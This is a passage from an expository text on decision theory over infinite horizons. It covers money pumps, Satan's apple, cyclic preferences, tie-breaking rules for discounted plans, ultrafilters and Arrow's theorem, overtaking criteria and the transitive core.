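A transitive relation prevents finite cycles, but an agent can still lose by making infinitely many improvements. In the random waiting problem of the previous section, the plan to take the payoff of 1 one period later always eventually leads the plan to take it now. A cautious agent therefore postpones the payoff in every period and never takes it, although every plan it passed over eventually leads the plan of never taking it.

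The sequence works like a cycle with infinitely many steps. Philosophers call it a discontinuity at infinity when each plan is better than the one before but the limit is worse.

With discounting and bounded payoffs, distant payoffs hardly change the full value, so this drop can affect only leads that shrink toward zero as the horizon grows. In the waiting problem, every plan is worth 0.

Without these restrictions, an agent can incur a real loss. *Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) describes an agent that can produce one unit of value now or postpone, then two units or postpone, then three, and so on. At every step it can produce more by waiting, but if it always waits, it produces nothing.

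In the puzzle of Satan's apple, even stopping is not an option. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She wants above all to stay in the Garden, but she also wants as much apple as possible. She will be expelled if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more gives her more apple and doesn't change whether the total is finite. She therefore has a reason to take each piece, but if she takes them all, she is expelled.

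If Eve chooses the whole set at once, she should ignore this piece-by-piece reasoning. There is no best set, but taking a million pieces is far better than taking all of them. If she decides one piece at a time, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself, meaning make her present choice control her later ones. If she is certain she can't, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Each adviser is right to recommend taking that piece, even though she is expelled if she follows all their recommendations.

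The binding must be very reliable, because if Eve still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she will take infinitely many with probability 1.

On this view, a perfectly rational agent can be ruined merely because it can't bind itself, so ruin need not be a sign of irrationality. This challenges money-pump arguments in general. Gustafsson answers a version of this challenge in which an exploiter offers more and more money in an infinite series of trades. The agent can stop at any point and keep its gains, but if it accepts every offer, it must return everything and pay extra. If rationality required the agent to accept every offer, it would foresee the loss at the first one and have a reason to refuse. Rationality therefore can't require the agent to accept them all.

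The other agent avoids the loss by refusing the first trade, which ends the series. That answer does not help Eve, because if she is going to take all the later pieces anyway, refusing the first only leaves her with less apple.

Gustafsson also concedes that any agent must forgo some sure gain in the infinite series, since it could always have stopped one trade later. A money-pump argument must therefore treat only exploitation, not every missed gain, as a sign of irrationality. The cautious agent in the waiting problem shows no such sign, because nobody takes anything from it.

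### In defence of cyclic preferences

Even people who accept that the pumps work disagree about what they prove. Rabinowicz grants that a modified pump exploits an agent with cyclic preferences and foresight, but doubts that this makes the preferences irrational.

One defence is resolute choice, in which the agent decides at the start to refuse every offer and sticks to that decision. In the three-offer pump, it would keep A without losing anything. Gustafsson replies that when the exploiter offers C at the last node, the agent prefers C, all things considered, and acting against such a preference is irrational. If the agent has changed its preferences to avoid the loss, the original ones were flawed. If it refuses because it dislikes being pumped, it is giving weight to a sunk cost, since it can no longer get back what it gave up.

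An agent that can bind itself has an extra option at the first node, so it faces a different decision tree. Gustafsson adds that one can always make that option unattractive by attaching a cost to it. The money-pump argument therefore still works as a test of preferences across all possible situations. But an agent trading in actual situations can still avoid the pump in practice if it can bind itself at low cost.

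The decision theorist Peter Fishburn argues that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings, and that decision theorists' aversion to such preferences is unjustified. One of his examples has four equally likely states and four acts with prizes in dollars.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |
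| b | 9,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| c | 8,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| d | 7,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |

Act a pays 1,000 more than b in three of the four states and 3,000 less in the other. The same is true of b against c, c against d, and d against a. If someone prefers the act that is more likely to pay more, their preferences therefore form a one-way cycle, for the same reason that an agent's do when it applies the majority rule to A, B and C.

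Fishburn also describes numerical representations of such preferences. In one, φ(x, y) measures how strongly the agent prefers x to y, with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y), and the strength of a preference between two lotteries is the average of φ over their possible outcomes. Suppose φ is 1 for A over B, B over C and C over A. The agent can then choose a lottery with a one-third chance of each plan, which is no worse than any single plan because one of its prizes is better than that plan and one is worse by the same amount. The lottery is also no worse than any other lottery over the three plans. But once the agent draws A, it again prefers C, so a trader can start the money pump after the draw.

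One reply to Fishburn's example is that all four acts offer the same prizes with the same chances. Gustafsson assumes that if each prize of one gamble is a worse version of an equally likely prize of another, the first gamble is worse. If every prize of a is reduced by one dollar, each is one dollar below an equally likely prize of b. By this principle b is then better, although a still pays more in three of the four states. Someone who cares about how the prizes match up state by state, perhaps because they would regret choosing the other act, can reject the principle.

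In the steady-margin example, each plan's running total is similarly 2 at a third of the horizons, 1 at a third and 0 at a third. If 0.3 is subtracted from A's total at every horizon, its totals become 1.7, 0.7 and −0.3, each 0.3 below a total that B has equally often. B then looks better, although A is still ahead at two of every three horizons. But comparing the totals by how often they occur treats equal long-run frequency as equal probability, and no probability distribution over infinitely many stopping dates gives every date the same chance.

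## Rules that rank the same options transitively

The simplest rule that avoids the cycles ranks plans by full discounted value and treats plans with equal values as equally good. Each plan gets one number, so the ranking is complete and transitive. It gives the same order as "leads eventually" whenever two values differ. It ranks A, B and C as equally good, and likewise D, E and F, even though D is ahead of E at every horizon.

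An agent needs a way to break ties if it cares about leads that shrink to zero, and a different rule if it does not discount.

### Adding up the shortfalls

A plan's shortfall at horizon T is its full value minus its running total, which equals δ^T · w_(T+1). One way to break ties is to add up each plan's shortfalls over all horizons and prefer the plan with the smallest sum. The rotating plans have the following shortfalls at δ = ½.

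| Plan | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 3 | First three | All horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 5/7 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 6/7 |
| C | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/4 | 10/7 |

The pattern repeats every three horizons at one eighth the size, so the full sum is 8/7 of the sum for the first three. A ranks first, then B, then C.

This order is also the order of their values at a slightly lower discount factor. The payoff in period t is missing from the running totals at horizons 1 to t−1, so the sum of the shortfalls counts it t−1 times:

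sum of shortfalls = δx₂ + 2δ²x₃ + 3δ³x₄ + ….

The full value is x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …, and its derivative with respect to δ is x₂ + 2δx₃ + 3δ²x₄ + …. The sum of shortfalls is therefore δ times the derivative. If two plans tie at δ, the one with the smaller sum loses less value when δ falls. At δ = 0.49, for example, A is worth about 0.986, B about 0.983 and C about 0.972. At a slightly higher δ the order reverses, so this way of breaking ties favours impatience.

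The rule can also produce ties. The shortfalls of D add up to 1/3, while those of E and F both add up to 4/3, because E leads F at odd horizons and trails it at even ones by margins that cancel in total. Yet E is worth more than F at every discount factor except ½, since the difference in value is 2(δ − ½)²/(1 − δ²). An agent could break the tie by also comparing second derivatives.

A more serious problem is that the rule can favour one plan even though another is ahead from some horizon on. Suppose L pays 0, then 2, then nothing, and M pays 1, then −0.5, then 0.5 forever. At δ = ½ both are worth 1. L's running totals are 0, 1, 1, 1, … and M's are 1, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375, …, so L leads from horizon 2 on. The rule still favours M, because M's lead at the first horizon is larger than all of L's later leads combined. L's shortfalls therefore add up to 1 and M's to only ½.

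A finite decision problem always has a best strategy under this rule. If the agent uses only optimal actions, its expected shortfall at T is δ^T times the expected continuation value of the next state. Minimising the sum of these shortfalls is then an ordinary discounted problem, which some stationary strategy solves. In the random waiting problem, where for every strategy there is another that eventually leads it, taking the 1 immediately is best under the rule. All the strategies there are worth 0, so the best one has the largest sum of running totals. That sum is 7/3 if the agent takes the 1 in period 1, and each period of delay halves it.

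### Random end dates

An agent that does not know when the plan will stop can give each horizon a probability and rank plans by their expected running total. Again each plan gets one number, so no cycle is possible. The payoff in period t counts only if the plan lasts until t, so

expected running total = Σ (probability of lasting until period t) · δ^(t−1) · x_t.

If the plan survives each period with probability q, it lasts until period t with probability q^(t−1), and the expected total is the full value at the discount factor qδ. If the agent does not discount, the factor is q, which matches the earlier interpretation of δ as a survival probability.

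In the undiscounted example with steady margins, the running totals of A, B and C take the values 2, 1 and 0 in rotation. With survival probability q, the expected totals are

- (2 + q²)/(1 + q + q²) for A,
- (1 + 2q)/(1 + q + q²) for B,
- (q + 2q²)/(1 + q + q²) for C.

At q = 0.9 these are about 1.037, 1.033 and 0.930, and the order is A, B, C for every q below 1.

When q is close to 1 and the agent also discounts, its expected total is approximately the full value minus (1 − q) times the sum of the shortfalls. So an agent should add up shortfalls if its plan could stop after any period but almost certainly won't. This is probably the best reason for the rule, and it also explains why M's early lead matters so much.

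The ranking depends on the stopping probabilities. If the plan is certain to stop at horizon 2, for example, the order is B, C, A. Plans with equal values at the combined factor qδ still have the same expected total under random stopping, so the agent needs another rule to rank them.

### Why the margins must count in proportion

At every horizon, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C. The same is true when the leads are summed across horizons, with or without weights, so if A beats B and B beats C on total lead, A also beats C. Counting only which option leads at each horizon ignores the sizes of the leads, which is how the majority cycle arises.

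A rule can take the sizes of the differences into account and still be intransitive. *The transitive core* (Nishimura 2018) gives an example from regret theory, in which a person compares two options state by state and gives large differences more than proportional weight. The three states are equally likely, and the options' payoffs in them are 2, 1 and 0 in rotation, like the running totals in the steady-margin example.

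Suppose the agent squares each lead before adding. A leads C by 2 at one horizon in three, which contributes 4, and C leads A by 1 at the other two, which contributes 2, so A beats C. In the same way, C beats B and B beats A, so the agent's preferences form a cycle in the opposite direction from the majority rule's. If the agent takes square roots instead, A's lead contributes about 1.4 and C's leads contribute 2, so C beats A and the cycle runs in the same direction as the majority rule's. If the agent adds the leads unchanged, all three pairs tie.

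Nishimura cites a theorem of Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) that generalizes this: regret-type preferences are transitive only if they reduce to expected utility. To have transitive preferences, the agent may convert running totals into utilities before comparing them, but it must then weigh differences in utility in proportion to their size.

### Choosing which horizons decide

A rule can also ignore the margins and still be transitive, if it fixes in advance which sets of horizons are decisive. X then beats Y if the set of horizons at which X leads is decisive. The choice of decisive sets must meet four conditions:

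- The empty set is not decisive.
- Any set that contains a decisive set is decisive.
- The horizons that two decisive sets have in common form a decisive set.
- For any set of horizons, either it or its complement is decisive.

Mathematicians call such a collection an ultrafilter. If it contains a set with just one horizon, that horizon determines every comparison. Otherwise the ultrafilter is called free, and no finite set is decisive, because whenever a decisive set is split into finitely many parts, one of the parts is decisive.

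The resulting ranking is transitive. If X leads Y on one decisive set of horizons and Y leads Z on another, X leads Z at every horizon in both sets, and these shared horizons also form a decisive set. The ranking is also complete. Each horizon belongs to one of three sets, depending on whether X leads, Y leads or they are level, and exactly one of these sets is decisive. For A, B and C, one of the three repeating groups of horizons is decisive, so the order is A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. For D, E and F, the order is either D, E, F or F, D, E.

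These rankings are closely related to the relations that compare long horizons:

- X leads Y infinitely often if and only if X beats Y under some free ultrafilter.
- X leads Y eventually if and only if X beats Y under every free ultrafilter.

To prove the first statement, let S be the set of horizons at which X leads. If S is decisive under a free ultrafilter, it is infinite, because no finite set is decisive. Conversely, suppose S is infinite. The collection of all sets that contain all but finitely many members of S meets the first three conditions, and the axiom of choice lets us enlarge it until it also meets the fourth. S is decisive under the resulting ultrafilter, so X beats Y. The ultrafilter is free because S remains decisive after we remove any finite set of horizons from it, and two sets with no horizon in common cannot both be decisive.

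The second statement follows. If X leads eventually, it fails to lead at only finitely many horizons. No free ultrafilter makes a finite set decisive, so S is decisive under every free ultrafilter. If X does not lead eventually, it fails to lead at infinitely many horizons. By the argument just given, some free ultrafilter makes those horizons decisive, and X does not beat Y under that ultrafilter.

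The cycle of A, B and C comes from combining several transitive rankings. A beats B under some free ultrafilters, B beats C under some, and C beats A under some, but no single ultrafilter gives all three results.

### Arrow's theorem with horizons as voters

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2023) states two conditions on these rules. Under unanimity, if every voter strictly prefers X to Y, so does the group. Under independence, the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks those two. With finitely many voters, any rule that meets both conditions has a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.

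Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that infinitely many voters can avoid a dictator. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) credits him with the first use of ultrafilters for this purpose. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained the result in 1972 by showing that, for any number of voters, the groups whose shared strict preferences always prevail form an ultrafilter. There is a dictator exactly when one of these groups consists of a single voter. Arrow's theorem follows because every ultrafilter on a finite set contains a set with only one member.

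Horizons can take the place of voters, with the plans ranked at each horizon by their running totals. The theorem requires that any combination of rankings be possible, and payoffs can be built from continuation values to produce any combination, even for plans of equal value. Every rule for ranking plans of equal value must therefore lack at least one of the properties that the theorem shows to be incompatible.

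| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Full discounted value | unanimity, since D and E tie |
| Leads at infinitely many horizons, or at most horizons | transitivity |
| Leads eventually | completeness |
| Highest total at one fixed horizon | freedom from a dictator |
| Smallest sum of shortfalls, or highest expected total | independence, since the sizes of leads matter |

A rule based on a free ultrafilter satisfies all the conditions, though perhaps not their intent. *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) studies such rules as "invisible dictatorships", in which the dictator is a point at infinity added to the set of voters. Here the dictator would be an imaginary horizon later than every real one. Independence is also harder to defend for horizons than for people, because the agent can compare the sizes of the leads at different horizons.

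### Rankings that nobody can write down

The usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice do not prove that free ultrafilters exist. Eastaugh notes that, under those axioms, Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the existence of a free ultrafilter on every infinite set. The theorem is much weaker when restricted to countable families of voter groups and rankings, but it still does not provide a usable procedure. Eastaugh constructs a family that a computer can describe completely, but for which any rule without a dictator would contain enough information to solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

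A similar obstacle affects undiscounted streams under two common conditions. The Pareto condition ranks a stream higher than another if it pays more in some period and less in none. Under finite anonymity, exchanging the payoffs of two periods doesn't change a stream's rank. Some complete and transitive rankings meet both conditions. Applying a free ultrafilter to the running totals produces one, because exchanging two payoffs changes only finitely many totals. But William Zame (2007) and Lauwers, in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (2010), showed that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly.

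Lauwers proved that any such ranking would yield a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of numbers such that every infinite set of numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and others outside it. Its existence also requires the axiom of choice. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2019) studies the same connection for other combinations of Pareto and equity conditions, some of which imply sets with no well-defined length.

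These results apply to rankings of all streams, but smaller families of streams can be much easier to rank. If two plans of equal value have eventually periodic payoffs, as stationary strategies in a deterministic problem do, then the set of horizons at which one leads is also eventually periodic. An agent can compare such plans at the factorial horizons 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on. Every large enough factorial is a multiple of the period, so the order at these horizons eventually stops changing. This rule is explicit, complete and transitive, and it gives the orders C, A, B and F, D, E. However, the choice of horizons is arbitrary. Horizons one greater than each factorial give A, B, C and D, E, F instead.

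In a finite deterministic problem with discounting, one can avoid that arbitrary choice by ranking optimal strategies by the lowest continuation value they return to infinitely often. If one strategy eventually leads another, this value is lower for the leading strategy. Flesch and colleagues' path to the least valuable state is based on this idea. The rule ties A, B and C, ties D and F above E, and places the compromise plan H below G and K, although neither eventually leads H.

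### Weights that leave no best strategy

An ultrafilter gives each set of horizons a weight of 0 or 1. The diffuse charges described earlier, which give single dates no weight, can also give sets weights between 0 and 1, and the weight of two non-overlapping sets combined is the sum of their weights. Averaging payoffs with such a charge gives a complete and transitive ranking of strategies, but there may still be no best strategy.

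Flesch and colleagues (2026) prove this with a deterministic problem. In every odd period, the agent chooses either 1 now and 0 in the next period, or 0 now and 1 in the next period. The charge has two halves. One spreads its weight evenly over the odd periods. For every power of two, the other puts all its weight on the multiples of that power. No date is a multiple of every power of two, so this is possible only because single dates have no weight.

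Suppose the agent chooses the later payoff only when it falls on a multiple of 2^n, and the earlier payoff otherwise. It then receives 1 in every period to which the second half of the charge gives weight, and misses a share 1/2^(n−1) of the odd periods. Its average is 1 − 1/2^n, which is 0.875 for n = 3 and 0.999 for n = 10. The average rises with n, but no strategy reaches 1. To reach 1, the agent would have to choose the later payoff so rarely that it misses a zero share of the odd periods. The second half of the charge would then give its later payoffs no weight, and its average would fall to ½. Flesch and colleagues show that randomizing does not help.

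Transitivity therefore does not guarantee a choice when there are infinitely many options. The intransitive rule "leads infinitely often", however, still leaves an undominated pure strategy in every finite deterministic problem if the agent compares only pure strategies.

The failure depends on an unusual charge. A pure optimal strategy always exists when the charge consists of ordinary weights on individual dates that add up to 1. For example, the weights ½, ¼, ⅛, … give exponential discounting. A pure optimal strategy also exists for any charge that satisfies Neyman's time value of money principle, and any pure stationary strategy that is Blackwell optimal is optimal for all such charges.

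However, mixing the two kinds of weight can leave even a simple problem without a best plan. Suppose half of the evaluation is discounted at ½ and the other half is a long-run average. The agent can stay for 1 per period, or move once, receiving 0 in that period and 1.5 in every later period. Moving eventually raises the average, but each delay raises the discounted half. Moving in period 1 is worth 1.125, and moving in period 2 is worth about 1.19. With further delay, the value approaches 1.25 without reaching it, but never moving is worth only 1.

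### Averaging the leads without discounting

If there is no discounting and payoffs are bounded, two explicit rules rank many of the streams that keep overtaking each other. Average overtaking averages X's lead over Y at the first N horizons, and ranks X at least as good as Y if the lower limit of that average is at least zero as N grows. Limit-discounting subtracts Y's full discounted value from X's, and ranks X at least as good as Y if the lower limit of the difference is at least zero as δ approaches 1.

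The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … illustrate both rules. The first stream's lead over the second alternates between 1 and 0, so it averages ½. Its extra discounted value is 1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + … = 1/(1 + δ), which also approaches ½ as δ approaches 1. In the steady-margin example, the running totals of A, B and C all average 1, so the three plans tie under either rule. Of the three undiscounted streams, those that begin with 2 and 1 tie, and the one that begins with 1.5 is worse than both by an average of ½.

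Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, support the choice of averaging by deriving limit-discounting from three conditions. The first is the Pareto condition. The second, additivity, requires that adding the same stream to both options leave their ranking unchanged. The third is a compensation principle, under which postponing a stream by one period makes no difference if the agent receives the stream's long-run average in the empty first period. For example, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is as good as ½, 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

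For the central step of the proof, let s be the sequence of X's leads over Y, and assume that s is bounded and has an average.

1. X's payoff minus Y's in any period is the change in the lead, so subtracting Y from X gives the same stream as subtracting 0, s₁, s₂, … from s₁, s₂, s₃, ….
2. By additivity, X is therefore at least as good as Y exactly when s is at least as good as s postponed with a payoff of 0.
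3. By the compensation principle, s is as good as s postponed with a payoff equal to its own average.
4. The two postponed streams differ only in their first payoff. By the Pareto condition, X is at least as good as Y exactly when the average lead is at least zero.

Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that the three conditions determine the ranking of any two streams whose difference has a finite sum or is eventually periodic.

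Jonsson extends this to every stream that a stationary strategy can produce in a finite Markov decision problem, including problems with random transitions. Each such stream is a periodic sequence plus a part with a finite sum, so both rules can rank every pair, and they choose the same optimal strategies. Jonsson also considers other transitive rules that satisfy the Pareto condition, anonymity, additivity, a continuity condition, and stationarity, which means that inserting the same payoff at the start of two streams does not change their ranking. If any such rule selects a best stationary strategy, average overtaking also ranks that strategy best among stationary strategies.

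Outside this family, some pairs remain unranked. For example, if X's lead is 1 at horizon 1, −1 at the next two, 1 at the next four and so on, the average lead keeps moving between about ⅓ and −⅓. The forum post *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* suggests that in practice an agent may only need to compare streams from Markov decision problems, but raises the concern that these problems fix the payoff of each state, while people revise what they think states are worth.

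Both rules also depend on the order of the periods. Swapping each odd period with the even period after it turns 1, 0, 1, 0, … into 0, 1, 0, 1, … and changes the sign of the average lead. *Generalized time-invariant overtaking* (Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee, 2008) finds that calling these two streams equally good conflicts with stationarity, which requires them to remain equally good when a 0 is put in front of each. The first stream then becomes the second, which is by assumption as good as the first. The second becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which is worse than the first by the Pareto condition, so the delayed streams are not equally good.

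Asheim and colleagues prefer to leave such pairs unranked. In the version of their criterion that adds up payoffs, X is better than Y only if X has the higher total over some finite set of periods and over every larger finite set that includes it. The order of the periods does not affect the ranking. Applied to the discounted payoffs of D, E and F, the criterion ranks D above E, because D gets 0.5 more in the first period and less in every later one, but it leaves F unranked. It cannot rank A, B and C at all. When periods are dates in one agent's plan, it seems legitimate to take their order into account, so the objection to averaging is stronger for populations than for plans.

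Neither averaging nor limit-discounting breaks ties among discounted plans. If we apply either rule to payoffs that the agent has already discounted, any lead one tied plan has over another shrinks to zero, and so does the average lead. The rule then ranks plans only by their full discounted value.

### Removing the conflicting comparisons

Instead of replacing an intransitive relation, an agent can keep the part of it that other comparisons do not contradict. Nishimura calls this part the transitive core. X is at least as good as Y in the core if two conditions hold for every option Z on the menu:

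- If Z is at least as good as X, then Z is at least as good as Y.
- If Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

Nishimura proves that this is the only method that satisfies six axioms. One is that the core ranks X at least as high as Y only if the original relation does. Another is that the core keeps every comparison that is not part of a cycle, where a cycle may include ties as long as one preference in it is strict.

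The method requires a complete relation, and "at least level infinitely often" is complete. It ranks D strictly above E and ties the other two pairs. In the core, F is not at least as good as D, because the original relation makes E at least as good as F but not at least as good as D. E is not at least as good as F in the core either, because the original relation makes F at least as good as D, but not E. The reverse comparisons pass both tests, so the core ranks D first, then F, then E.

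This inference makes sense for the coffee drinker who cannot taste one grain of sugar. Nishimura shows that if a person is indifferent only because differences in utility are too small to notice, the core recovers the order of the options' utilities, provided they span more than twice the smallest noticeable difference. But D and F tie because each keeps overtaking the other, not because the agent can't see which is ahead. The core's ranking of F above E is especially doubtful, since E is worth more than F at every discount factor except ½, and their shortfalls at ½ have the same sum.

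The ranking also depends on what else is on the menu. Suppose we add a plan that pays −0.5 and then repeats 2.75, −1. This plan is worth 1, is behind F at every horizon, and is ahead of D at the even ones. It is therefore as good as D but not as good as F, so D no longer ranks above F. Likewise, a plan that pays 0.25 and then repeats 0, 2.25 is behind E at every horizon but ahead of F at the odd ones, so adding it means F no longer ranks above E. Nobody would choose either plan while F and E are available, but adding both leaves D above E as the only ranking among D, E and F.

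On a menu of all streams with bounded payoffs, the core is exactly the relation "at least level eventually". If Y is ahead of X at infinitely many horizons, some stream is level with X at those horizons and slightly behind Y at all others, which rules out ranking X at least as high as Y. Nishimura has a parallel result for a group whose members share a utility function but disagree about probabilities. If the group ranks one option at least as high as another whenever some member does, the core keeps only the comparisons on which all members agree.

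How the core ranks A, B and C depends on the relation the agent starts from. If each plan is at least level with the others infinitely often and they are the only options, all three tie and the core keeps the ties. If the agent starts from the majority rule, every comparison between two of the plans conflicts with the third, and the core leaves all three unranked.
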